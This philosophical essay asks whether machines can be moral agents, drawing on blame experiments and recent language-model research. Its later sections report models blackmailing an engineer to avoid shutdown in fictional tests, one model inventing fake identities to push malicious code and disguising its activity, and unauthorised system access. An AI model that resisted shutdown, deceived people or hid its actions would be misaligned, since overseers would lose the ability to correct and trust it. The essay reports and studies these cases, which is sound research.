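Shepherd (2014), in *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility*, asked 179 adults about Sal, a machine of the future that looks, talks and acts just like a human. A man leaves his wallet on a café table. In one version Sal returns it, and in another Sal steals it. Some participants read that machines like Sal really feel pain, experience emotions, see colours and consciously deliberate. Others read that the machines do none of these things.

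Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that Sal acted of his own free will, on a scale from 1 to 6. The average was 4.98 for the conscious Sal and 2.97 for the unconscious Sal. Whether Sal stole the wallet or returned it made no difference, and ratings of moral responsibility followed the same pattern. The middle of the scale is 3.5, so participants leaned against saying that the unconscious Sal acted freely but did not flatly deny it.

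The two descriptions of Sal differ in several ways at once, so we can't tell which difference mattered. In *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, Nahmias, Allen and Loveall tried to find out which differences matter. In their first study, 324 students read either about humans or about robots that behaved exactly like humans. One robot yells when a car door slams on its hand, and another gently frees a whining dog's paw from a grate. The students attributed less free will and responsibility to the robots than to humans who did the same things. Whether the robots had learned how to behave or were fully pre-programmed made no detectable difference. If these students are typical, most people wouldn't think version B of the courier has more free will than version A just because B had learned what to do.

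In the second study, 278 students read either that the robots were conscious or that they only seemed to be. Students who read that the robots were conscious attributed more free will to them, but the difference only just reached statistical significance. The two groups did not differ detectably in how much moral responsibility they attributed to the robots. This weakly supports Shepherd's result about free will but does not support his result about responsibility.

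Nahmias and his colleagues suspected that consciousness matters to people because of emotion. The students had also rated how much the robots could feel emotions such as fear, guilt and pride. Once the researchers took these ratings into account, describing the robots as conscious made no further difference to the free-will ratings. Ratings of whether the robots experienced sounds and smells did not predict free-will ratings. The researchers propose that people see an agent as free only if things can matter to it, and that nothing can matter to an agent without emotions.

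However, the researchers didn't vary the robots' emotions separately. A student who pictured the robots as very humanlike might have rated them high on both emotion and freedom without inferring one from the other. A better test would compare robots that feel guilt but can't smell anything with robots that enjoy the smell of coffee but never feel guilt.

### Robots in moral dilemmas

In two online experiments with 316 participants in total, Bertram Malle and colleagues presented a dilemma in which either a human or a robot could sacrifice one person to save several others. Participants expected the sacrifice more from the robot than from the human, and they blamed the robot more for not making it. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, which reviews this research, adds that people blamed humans considerably more for acting than for doing nothing, but blamed robots almost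 as much for doing nothing as for acting.

People may blame a robot more because they think it is less of a moral agent. A man who can't bring himself to kill one person to save four has an excuse that most of us understand. Participants may have blamed the robot for failing to act because they assumed it felt no horror and only had to compare the number of deaths.

Most participants in the early studies were American. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, compared Japanese and American participants and found parallel patterns of blame. But the review describes a study by Komatsu in which people's judgements of whether a choice was wrong did not depend on whether a human or a robot made it, or on whether the choice was to act or to do nothing. These results may be compatible, because people can agree that a choice was wrong but disagree about how much to blame whoever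 made it.

People may blame a robot for a decision without wanting it to make such decisions. In nine studies described in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray found that people disliked machines making moral decisions about driving, law, medicine and war, partly because they thought machines lacked a complete mind.

### Blame for present-day AI

Sal was imaginary and unlike anything people had met in 2014, but more recent experiments describe systems that people might use. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments with almost 700 people from Britain and the United States. In the first, a user tells an AI system to make money, and it does so by hacking into bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, the 50 participants rated the AI's blame at 78 on average and the user's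 at 45.

Two further experiments varied who chose the hacking and who carried it out. In some versions the user ordered the AI to hack the accounts, and in others the AI picked this method itself. Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so an AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. The table shows the average blame for whoever did the hacking.

| Who did the hacking | Followed an order to hack | Chose to hack in order to make money |
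|---|---|---|
| AI | 47 | 74 |
| Human | 87 | 94 |

Participants blamed the human more than the AI in both columns, but the gap was 40 points when the hacker followed an order and 20 when the hacker chose the method. They seem to have thought that an AI is less able than a human to refuse an order to commit a crime. In another version, the AI also chose its own goal, which was to gain power in society, but this made no significant difference to how much people blamed it.

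Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found no such preference for blaming humans. Across three studies, participants blamed whoever had broken a norm, whether human or machine.

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to some harm, such as a fake kidnapping that relied on a cloned voice. The jurors first learned the legal meaning of fault, which involves a lack of care, and then divided the fault between the victim, the user, the company that had deployed the AI, and the AI itself. Only 36% gave the AI any share. The legal training may have made the jurors more careful about what they were judging, though the cases also differed from the bank hacking in many other ways.

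The main earlier finding therefore still holds for present systems: many people will blame a machine. Whether they blame machines more or less than humans is not equally settled. Malle's participants blamed a robot more than a human for refusing to sacrifice someone, while Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed a human more than a machine for robbing a bank. These results are compatible because only Malle's participants were judging a dilemma in which someone dies whatever the choice. Neither experiment shows how people would judge the courier.

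People also seem to blame AI more when they see it as having a more humanlike mind. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes a study that found this pattern in participants' responses to real incidents, such as software that automatically gave photos racist labels.

### What the answers may measure

Someone who gives an AI 74 out of 100 for blame may not believe that it has a mind and did wrong, though that is the simplest explanation. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado divided the AI into a language model, which planned the hacking, and a software tool, which carried it out. When the AI had chosen to hack, participants gave the tool 79 for blame and the model 70. They are unlikely to have thought that the system contained two wrongdoers. They may instead have been rating how much each part contributed to a bad result, as when a farmer blames the rain for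 a poor harvest.

Answers can also depend on how researchers word the story. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* removed words about mental states from its stories and clarified the question about responsibility. Participants then saw good results as more intentional than bad ones, for both humans and robots. With the original wording, participants had seen humans' bad results as more intentional than their good ones.

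Even a sincere-sounding statement may not express a belief. In *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, Peters (2026) distinguishes ten attitudes someone might have when saying a chatbot is conscious. The speaker might be giving the answer they think a survey expects, showing loyalty to other fans of the chatbot, or playing along as they would with a cartoon character. They might treat the chatbot as conscious to be on the safe side, without believing that it is. Or they might believe it, with or without good reason. Someone can also deny that a chatbot is conscious and still feel guilty after insulting it. The attitudes of people who blame robots may be just as varied, and we can't tell from a number on a scale which attitude someone has.

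Nguyen and colleagues told their jurors that an AI system isn't a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again, this time without blaming the AI. If "the AI was at fault" were just shorthand for "the company was at fault", the jurors should have moved the AI's whole share to the company. But some of that share moved to the victim or the user in between 27% and 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on how one calculates it. So the shorthand explanation doesn't fit all the jurors. The range is wide because it is hard to trace blame from one answer to the next. For example, a juror who scaled up everyone else's share would also have given more to the victim, without having changed her mind about him.

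People may also blame a machine because they want to blame something. Shepherd's evidence for this motive comes from a story about a human, Jim, whose left hand sometimes does things he can't consciously control. The hand punches a man. Some participants read that Jim was violent and proud of it, and others that he was a pacifist. On the six-point scale, participants rated the violent Jim 4.23 for blame and the pacifist 3.20, although neither consciously controlled the punch. Shepherd suggests that participants wanted to blame the violent Jim, and that this biased their judgement.

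The patient could be in a similar position, since she has suffered badly and the robot is the obvious target. But if people blamed machines only because they wanted a culprit, they should blame a machine less once they have a guilty human to blame. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped the safety tests, participants blamed the user less but the AI about as much as before. In one of Meier and colleagues' studies, however, more blame for one agent meant less for the other.

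### Coeckelbergh and Gunkel on appearances

All these explanations assume that people can be right or wrong about whether the robot is a moral agent. Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, proposes that we ask how the robot appears to us instead of what it really is. The standard account of moral agency requires mental states, and he thinks we can't establish these even in other humans. In everyday life we don't try to. We treat our colleagues as free and responsible because of how they act and speak, and we treat dogs as if they had wills of their own. In his view, even a court that asks whether a murderer acted freely can judge only by appearances.

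Coeckelbergh concludes that if a robot appears to have the freedom, reason and moral imagination we expect of a responsible human, we are justified in holding it "virtually" responsible, whatever goes on inside it. The blame and punishment should be virtual too, so it would be enough for the robot to look unhappy when we scolded it. He didn't think any robot of 2009 appeared to be a moral agent, and said that until one did, we should blame users and designers. Chatbots that apologise and defend their decisions come much closer to his standard.

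David Gunkel takes a related view, drawing on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas. He thinks we have to respond to others before we know what they are, and that their moral standing comes from this relationship rather than from properties such as consciousness. This reverses the usual order in philosophy, which is to find out what something is before deciding how to treat it. Gunkel applies the idea mostly to moral patients, asking whether robots could have rights.

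Some things depend on how people treat them. A banknote is money because people accept it as money, but a poisonous mushroom is still poisonous if a whole village thinks it is safe to eat. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel's view is right only if moral standing is more like money. This is easier to accept for moral patients than for moral agents. People can protect a robot just by deciding to, as they protect a flag or a shrine, but blaming a robot doesn't make it able to weigh reasons.

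Coeckelbergh's example of courts also seems to support his opponents. When new evidence shows that a convicted man was somewhere else on the night of the murder, we say that he was never guilty and that the court made a mistake. Coeckelbergh accepts that some reconstructions of a crime are "more adequate than others", but it is hard to say what makes them more adequate unless they come closer to what the accused really did and meant. He also compares social life with the theatre, where we don't ask whether an actor really has the character's feelings. But in the theatre we know that the actors are pretending, which is why we don't treat Othello's killing of Desdemona as a real murder.

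### Mistakes and masks

People have mistaken other things for moral agents and failed to recognize real ones. Medieval courts tried pigs for killing children, and the townspeople in Twain's *Huckleberry Finn* don't treat Jim as someone whose complaints deserve an answer. If moral agency depended only on how people treat you, neither would have been a mistake. Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that people who call language models moral agents are making the same kind of mistake as the medieval courts, because the models don't own what they produce as commitments. A survey showing that many people treat the models as moral agents wouldn't prove him wrong.

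Robots raise an additional problem because a manufacturer decides how they appear. As Coeckelbergh says, "We can give them the mask, the appearance we want." In the study that Scimex describes, the researcher made some of the AI systems seem more human by giving them a name, an age, a height and a hobby. Participants who read these descriptions put less blame on the company behind the AI, even though the added details didn't change the system's abilities or who was responsible for the photo labels.

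Peters gives the commercial example of Replika, a companion chatbot whose makers advertise it as "emotionally intelligent" and an "empathetic friend" while stating on a less prominent page of their website that it isn't sentient. Peters calls this strategic pretence, because it lets a company benefit from users' belief that the chatbot feels something without committing itself to the claim. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns against treating a humanlike presentation as evidence of moral status without adequate evidence of the underlying capacities.

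Suppose the courier's manufacturer put version A's software into a robot with a kind face and a trembling voice, and version B's into a plain metal box. If looks and tone were enough, the first would have the better claim to be a moral agent. Coeckelbergh could reply that a robot's appearance includes how it performs over time, so version A would no longer seem to be a moral agent once it stopped for a sunbather. This makes his view more plausible but less distinctive, because we would also find out whether a robot responds to moral reasons by observing it for a long time in varied situations. Its appearance would then matter as evidence of what the robot is.

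### Strawson on resentment and gratitude

The most influential attempt to base responsibility on how people treat one another is P. F. Strawson's 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*. Strawson starts from "reactive attitudes" such as resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings, which are responses to the good will, ill will or indifference that others show us. If a man treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you will resent him only in the second case. Strawson thinks that to hold someone responsible is to be prepared to respond to him in these ways, and that we can do this without first proving a theory about free will. He doubts that we could give up these attitudes even if determinism were proved true.

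Strawson describes two ways resentment can turn out to be misplaced. You may learn that the person didn't know your hand was there, which excuses this act but leaves them a responsible person. Or you may learn that they are a small child or severely deranged. You then tend to take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, and think about how to manage, treat or train them instead of resenting them.

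This helps Coeckelbergh less than it might seem to. Even if holding someone responsible consists in having certain attitudes, and people come to have them towards robots, those attitudes can be mistaken. Resentment involves taking someone to have shown ill will or indifference, and that can be false. A driver who curses his car on a cold morning doesn't make the car responsible, and if asked whether he really thinks the car meant to make him late, he will say no. Strawson rejects the demand to justify the whole practice of holding people responsible from outside, but the practice has its own standards for correcting particular reactions.

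Those standards may need correction too. *Who is responsible?* (2025) argues that our ordinary ways of blaming don't account for power and discrimination, and that social robots make this problem more visible. If people blamed a robot with a foreign accent more harshly than an identical one with a local accent, their sincerity wouldn't justify the harsher blame.

Philosophers also use Strawson's ideas to argue that machines can't be responsible. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) mentions an argument that combines his reactive attitudes with Hannah Arendt's account of responsibility to conclude that language models can't be accountable for what they write. Nahmias and colleagues think that on a view like Strawson's, we see others as responsible only if we take them to feel and express these attitudes themselves. Version B could then be a proper target of resentment only if it could feel something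 like guilt in return. But resentment also presupposes that the other person could have regarded us differently, and perhaps a robot could regard people well or badly without feeling anything. Strawson's account doesn't clearly settle whether the ability to feel or the ability to regard others well or badly matters more.

It is also doubtful that the experiments measured reactive attitudes at all. Carro and Lagnado's participants moved a slider to judge a fictional theft from strangers. They may have felt indignation on the victims' behalf, but nobody had done anything to the participants themselves. The patient lay in hospital for a month and might truly resent version B for leaving her to wait. Her resentment would make sense if the robot had known that she was in danger and given this too little weight. If an engineer showed her that the robot had represented only a parcel number and a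 deadline, she might stay just as angry, but it would make sense for her to be angry only with someone else.

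## How do present AI systems measure up?

Version B of the courier has whatever abilities its story gives it, but we have to test real machines to learn what they can do. Most of the informative tests from 2025 and 2026 were of large language models and agents built on them, not robots. Martela thinks such agents have functional free will, but a moral choice requires more.

There is less evidence about robots, partly because the physical world is harder to work in. Sifakis (2026) writes in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that AI agents are useful mainly in digital settings and still fall well short of doing physical work reliably. Safety-critical systems need failure rates of about one in 100 million hours, or one in roughly 11,000 years for a single robot running day and night. Sifakis says AI components alone can't currently guarantee this.

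Reliability isn't a condition of moral agency, since a human courier who often drops parcels still makes moral choices. The evidence about language models also matters for robots, because engineers could use a language model to weigh people's needs in a robot courier. But in the tests the model reads in a story that someone is hurt, whereas a robot would have to work this out from a camera and a microphone. Success in the tests would show at most that a robot could weigh a need once it had noticed it.

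### Goals of its own

Formosa and colleagues argue that existing AI systems aren't agents even in the basic sense in which a bacterium is one. A bacterium swims towards food and away from poison, and constantly adjusts what it does to stay alive. In their view, it is an agent because it has a goal of its own and pursues it flexibly. It isn't conscious, but they don't think basic agency requires consciousness.

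They give two main reasons for thinking that AI systems lack this. First, the systems optimise outcomes that somebody specified in advance, so their apparent goals are only a result of their design. Second, the systems don't learn from their experiences as they happen, and can't change their own behaviour. On this account, language models only react to prompts and can't go beyond their training.

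The claim about behaviour is no longer accurate. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents built from a language model called Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had to correct one fault in another model, such as a tendency to deceive or flatter. It searched the scientific literature, proposed a training method, tried it out for about half an hour on a single chip, and used the score to improve its next attempt, so it was changing its behaviour in response to what had just happened. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve their results.

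A defender of the argument could reply that the model itself doesn't change while it works. The numbers it learned in training are normally fixed, and it can take account of its failed attempts only because the software keeps a record of them. Animals are different in this respect, but it's hard to see why the difference should matter so much. The woman whose brain injury prevents her from forming new memories is still an agent, and a notebook could help her as the software's record helps the model.

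The claim about goals is partly right. Chen and colleagues chose which faults the agents should correct and how to measure success. But nobody specified the steps in between, which can include things nobody wanted. Fourie describes a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which a model called Claude Mythos 5 looked up the people who maintained a piece of software, invented several fake identities, and tried to trick one of these people into approving malicious code. When someone challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Fourie treats this as anecdotal evidence of instrumental goals, which are goals a system adopts because they help it reach the one it was given.

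The AI agent got its final goal from people and many of its intermediate goals from its own planning. The bacterium didn't choose its final goal either, because its drive to survive came from evolution. If getting a final goal from elsewhere disqualifies the AI agent, it should disqualify the bacterium too.

The argument has a better basis in the enactivists' requirement that things can go well or badly for the agent itself, since nothing bad happens to the research agent if the other model keeps flattering people. But some language models have seemed to protect themselves. In tests published in 2025 by Anthropic, which makes Claude, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional story to avoid being shut down.

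This is weak evidence that a model cares about surviving. In one example, the model argued that being shut down would prevent it from serving American interests, the goal the story had given it. Anthropic's researchers also suspect that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved like the AIs in science fiction.

Moral choice also probably doesn't depend on this kind of goal. A dying man who has stopped eating and no longer wants to live can still decide to leave his savings to a hospital instead of to the nephew who expects them. His body is still keeping itself going, as an enactivist would point out, but that isn't what makes his decision a moral one.

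### Agency as a profile

Leonard Dung describes agency by five dimensions, as Ranisch and Salloch (2026) explain in *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*. The dimensions are goal-directedness, autonomy from outside intervention, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Together they make up a system's agency profile, which Dung uses instead of a single line between agents and everything else. Two systems can both be agents to some degree and have very different profiles, as the bacterium and Chen and colleagues' research agent seem to. The table is a rough attempt to compare them.

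| | Bacterium | AI research agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeks food and avoids poison | Seeks higher scores on safety tests |
| Autonomy | Needs nobody to start or direct it | Needs somebody to set the task, but not to direct each step |
| Efficacy | Changes only its immediate surroundings | Can retrain another AI model |
| Planning | Little or none | Chooses a method, tests it and revises it |
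| Intentionality | Doubtful | Disputed |

On this view, the bacterium is more independent, but the AI system plans much better and can do much more, so it would be misleading to say simply that the bacterium is an agent and the AI system isn't. Dung's approach and that of Formosa and colleagues are both compatible with most of the table. They conflict over whether the research agent's goals and plans count as real if they result from design and training.

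Ranisch and Salloch describe intentionality as the ability to act for reasons, and say that some philosophers attribute it to AI without assuming the system has mental states. Intentionality is the most important row for moral choice, and we can't infer it from the other four. An agent that emptied people's bank accounts could score highly on goals, autonomy, efficacy and planning, and we still wouldn't know whether it could treat a pensioner's loss as a reason to stop.

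A profile helps people decide how closely to supervise a system. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel have proposed a similar one for this purpose, made up of autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. But Fourie points out that such profiles don't show what type of agency a system has. A system with a high score is not necessarily a moral agent.

### Teaching a model why

The best recent evidence about moral reasons comes from an attempt to stop the blackmail. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. They used older models trained on text written before Anthropic published the test, so that the models couldn't have read about it.

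In the blackmail story, the model works for an organisation and reads in the organisation's emails that an engineer called Kyle is about to wipe it, with his superiors' approval. It also learns that Kyle is having an affair. The other two stories tempt the model to sabotage research or to frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did the harmful thing 22% of the time, averaged over all three stories.

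The researchers first generated thousands of similar stories, kept about 10,000 responses in which the model resisted the temptation, and trained it on those. This helped surprisingly little. They then trained it on responses that also discussed the ethics of the situation, which worked much better.

Finally, they trained the model on a different kind of conversation, in which a person asks for advice about a dilemma. For example, the person could achieve something reasonable by breaking a rule or avoiding supervision. The model is only the adviser and has nothing to gain. The table gives the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

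| What the model trained on | Tokens | Harmful acts in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Resisting them and explaining why | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with explanations | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advising people with dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice was as effective as the largest set of temptations, though it used about 1/28 as much text. Its quality mattered a great deal. Another copy of Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left out this final step, the model still did the harmful thing 19% of the time.

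They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which fictional AIs behave well. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Training on a large set of these documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In further experiments, the benefits lasted through later training by trial and error.

### Passing the test without improving

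Kutasov and colleagues then checked the models with a separate automated audit that looks for misbehaviour in many other situations. The model trained on advice did best overall. Training on stories similar to the tests lowered the scores on those tests but did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit. Kutasov and colleagues think this kind of training is risky because it makes a fault harder to detect without fixing it.

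The researchers believe the model resorted to blackmail because of a wider gap in its training. Nearly all its training in good behaviour had used ordinary chats, so it had learned little about how to behave when it could act on its own. Training it on thousands of stories about temptation at work could stop the blackmail without closing that gap. They admit they don't fully understand why some of their methods work better than others.

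A child taught only never to take money from her mother's purse may still take a note from her grandmother's coat. If she understands that the money belongs to somebody who would miss it, she doesn't need a separate lesson about coats. The advice seems to have worked more like teaching her that reason, because it changed what the model did in a situation it had never practised.

Other work at Anthropic makes this result look less typical. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the company's team that studies what goes on inside its models, reports that training meant to make models behave well "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

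Kutasov and colleagues show that some training can carry over, but they also found that the obvious method carried over badly, which is compatible with Lindsey's point that much training doesn't carry over. The results from Chen and colleagues' agents are more encouraging. Across ten faults, the agents' best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in audits made up of longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But these were well-defined faults with existing tests, and a model can flatter people less without becoming better at noticing when someone needs help.

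Events outside the laboratory support Lindsey's caution. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses the incident with the fake identities and three others in which Claude models got into real computer systems without permission. Anthropic had switched off some safeguards for these tests, and it blames both its own security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

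The models could have these faults and still be able to make moral choices. Before its extra training, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes wrote that using Kyle's affair against him "could be considered blackmail", and then did it because the stakes were high. We blame people who talk themselves into doing wrong in this way. If the model really recognised a reason against blackmail and gave it too little weight, it acted immorally, which only something capable of moral choice can do. But it may not have recognised a reason at all, and may only have produced a sentence that such stories usually contain.

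### From good behaviour to good reasons

The success of the advice is some evidence that the model responds to moral reasons. Reasons apply across situations that look different, so a model that had learned why coercion is wrong should avoid it both when it gives advice and when it acts, while we wouldn't expect that of a model that had only learned to avoid certain plots.

But the training may instead have taught the model to play a well-behaved character, one who doesn't blackmail people. One of Kutasov and colleagues' own findings fits this explanation. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the story had a randomly chosen name instead of Claude. A name makes no moral difference, so a model that responded only to moral reasons would have behaved the same whatever the AI was called.

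This shows that something other than moral reasons has a large effect on what the model does, but not that the model never responds to those reasons. A man who is more honest when he wears his police uniform may still return a wallet on his day off because its owner needs it.

The model's explanations can't settle the matter either. After training on advice, it considered five ways of responding to Kyle, rejected blackmail as manipulative, and accepted that the organisation had a right to shut it down. These look like good reasons, but Lindsey reports that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As models improve at this, what they write may leave out more of what led to their decisions. Lindsey's team therefore wants to inspect the model's internal activity directly, which might show whether the harm to Kyle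 played any part in the decision.

A more direct test would change one fact in Kyle's story at a time, as in the tests for the courier. The average rate of blackmail can't distinguish moral competence from correct-sounding answers, because a model could avoid blackmail by refusing to mention anyone's secrets. The table lists some changes that would expose such a model and others that should make no difference.

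| Change to the story | What a morally competent model would do |
|---|---|
| The AI has a different name | The same as before |
| Kyle's secret is a gambling debt, not an affair | The same as before |
| Kyle is secretly selling patients' records | Report him to the right person, but not bargain with him |
| Kyle has forged his superiors' approval | Tell them, even though this may also save the AI |

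The last change reveals the most. A model that has learned only that self-preservation looks bad might let Kyle go ahead with the wipe, although his superiors would want to know about the forgery. A model that reports him might do so to save itself, so researchers would also need a version in which Kyle forges an approval to wipe a different system. Kutasov and colleagues didn't design their tests to make these distinctions, and the name they changed shouldn't matter.

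### Understanding

Language models are good at the kind of explaining that Hills's account of understanding requires. Her account also requires the ability to carry a conclusion over to a similar case, and the step from advising a person to resisting temptation is modest evidence that the models can do this.

Kutasov and colleagues looked for understanding in another way, because they worried that a model might learn to recite the constitution without absorbing it. They compared models trained on different amounts and mixtures of constitutional text. Models that remembered more of the constitution also gave better answers to open questions about values and blackmailed less. The researchers concluded that the models had to some extent internalised it.

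That is a reasonable conclusion if "internalised" means that the text affected what the models did. It is less clear that the models understood it. Some were trained on far more text than others, and more training might improve both memory and behaviour without one depending on the other. Similarly, pupils who spend longer at school know more historical dates and commit fewer burglaries, but the first doesn't cause the second.

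Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote its own moral advice when given the relevant part of the constitution. The new advice was much better, and training on it changed how the model acted. This suggests that some of its failures came from not using what it already knew. People have the same trouble, which is why it often helps to ask an angry friend what he would tell somebody else to do.

Formosa and colleagues would say that this may still be sophisticated pattern matching. But they think the most promising way to build a limited moral agent without consciousness is to combine learning from examples with general ethical principles that filter what the system learns. Claude's training already partly resembles this possible future system, since the constitution supplies principles and another copy of the model uses them to correct the examples. The evidence is mixed on whether existing systems also handle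 a wide enough range of new cases.

Sifakis objects to judging AI systems mainly by behaviour, because an agent we can trust must also act intentionally and understand the norms that apply to it. A moral agent must do the same. But we can look for understanding only in what a system does, what it says and what happens inside it. The objection is best taken as a demand for more varied evidence, and it would be unfair if no evidence could satisfy it.

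### Revising its values

The evidence is weakest on whether present systems can examine and change their values. Formosa and colleagues compare current systems to people who grew up under severe oppression. Training imposes values on the systems, often including human prejudices, and the systems can't critically revise those values.

Language models can criticise values, including their own. But if a user persuades a model to reject one of its rules, the model will usually still apply that rule to the next user, just as the courier agrees with the nurse about express customers but goes on favouring them. Ranisch and Salloch mention agents whose memories last across several interactions, which lets them evaluate past decisions. Such an agent could keep a note about the rule, though whoever runs the system could delete the note.

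Chen and colleagues' agents come closer, because they changed how other models behave and did it better than people could. An agent with that skill could in principle work out how to retrain a copy of itself. But the experiment doesn't show an agent deciding that one of its own values was mistaken and then changing it. People picked the faults, and improvement was defined by the tests.

Training may also teach a model values that it doesn't fully adopt. After teaching models the constitution, Kutasov and colleagues asked them what Claude thinks about various questions, and then what they themselves think. The answers differed, even in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. Similarly, someone who gives one answer about what a good Catholic believes and another about what he believes has learned a doctrine without fully adopting it. This comparison may be too generous to the models, since their answers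 might differ only because the questions were worded differently. If a model gives no stable answer about what it values, it is hard to say which values it would be revising.

### Limits that engineers choose

Some of this lack of independence is deliberate. Kutasov and colleagues got the most effective responses to the temptations by telling the model to argue openly against any rule it found unjust but leave the final decision to humans. They then trained the model on these responses so that it would question rules without acting on its own conclusions.

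In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. BNN Bloomberg links the draft to growing concern in the industry about controlling future AI in *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). The 37-page draft is meant to guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. It ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and completion of its task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules. If the pharmacy forbade unscheduled stops, a courier that followed such a code would presumably drive past the cyclist and radio for help, even if it judged that she needed it to stop.

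Limited independence need not prevent a machine from making moral choices. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) cites Max Weber's ideal civil servant, who carries out an order "exactly as if the order agreed with their own convictions". She gives up a good deal of independence at work, but she is still a moral agent and can refuse a monstrous order or resign. A model that could refuse a task would have something like the first option, but it could not resign.

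Schmitz and Bryson don't want AI systems in government to be moral agents. They argue that officials should be able to check a system's work and remain answerable for it. In their view, responsibility is lost only if people design the machine and the institution around it badly, so designers decide whether a public office ends up with a machine that nobody answers for.

Such decisions also make the evidence harder to interpret. If a model never acts against its instructions for moral reasons, observers can't tell from its behaviour alone whether it lacks the ability or its makers trained it not to use that ability.
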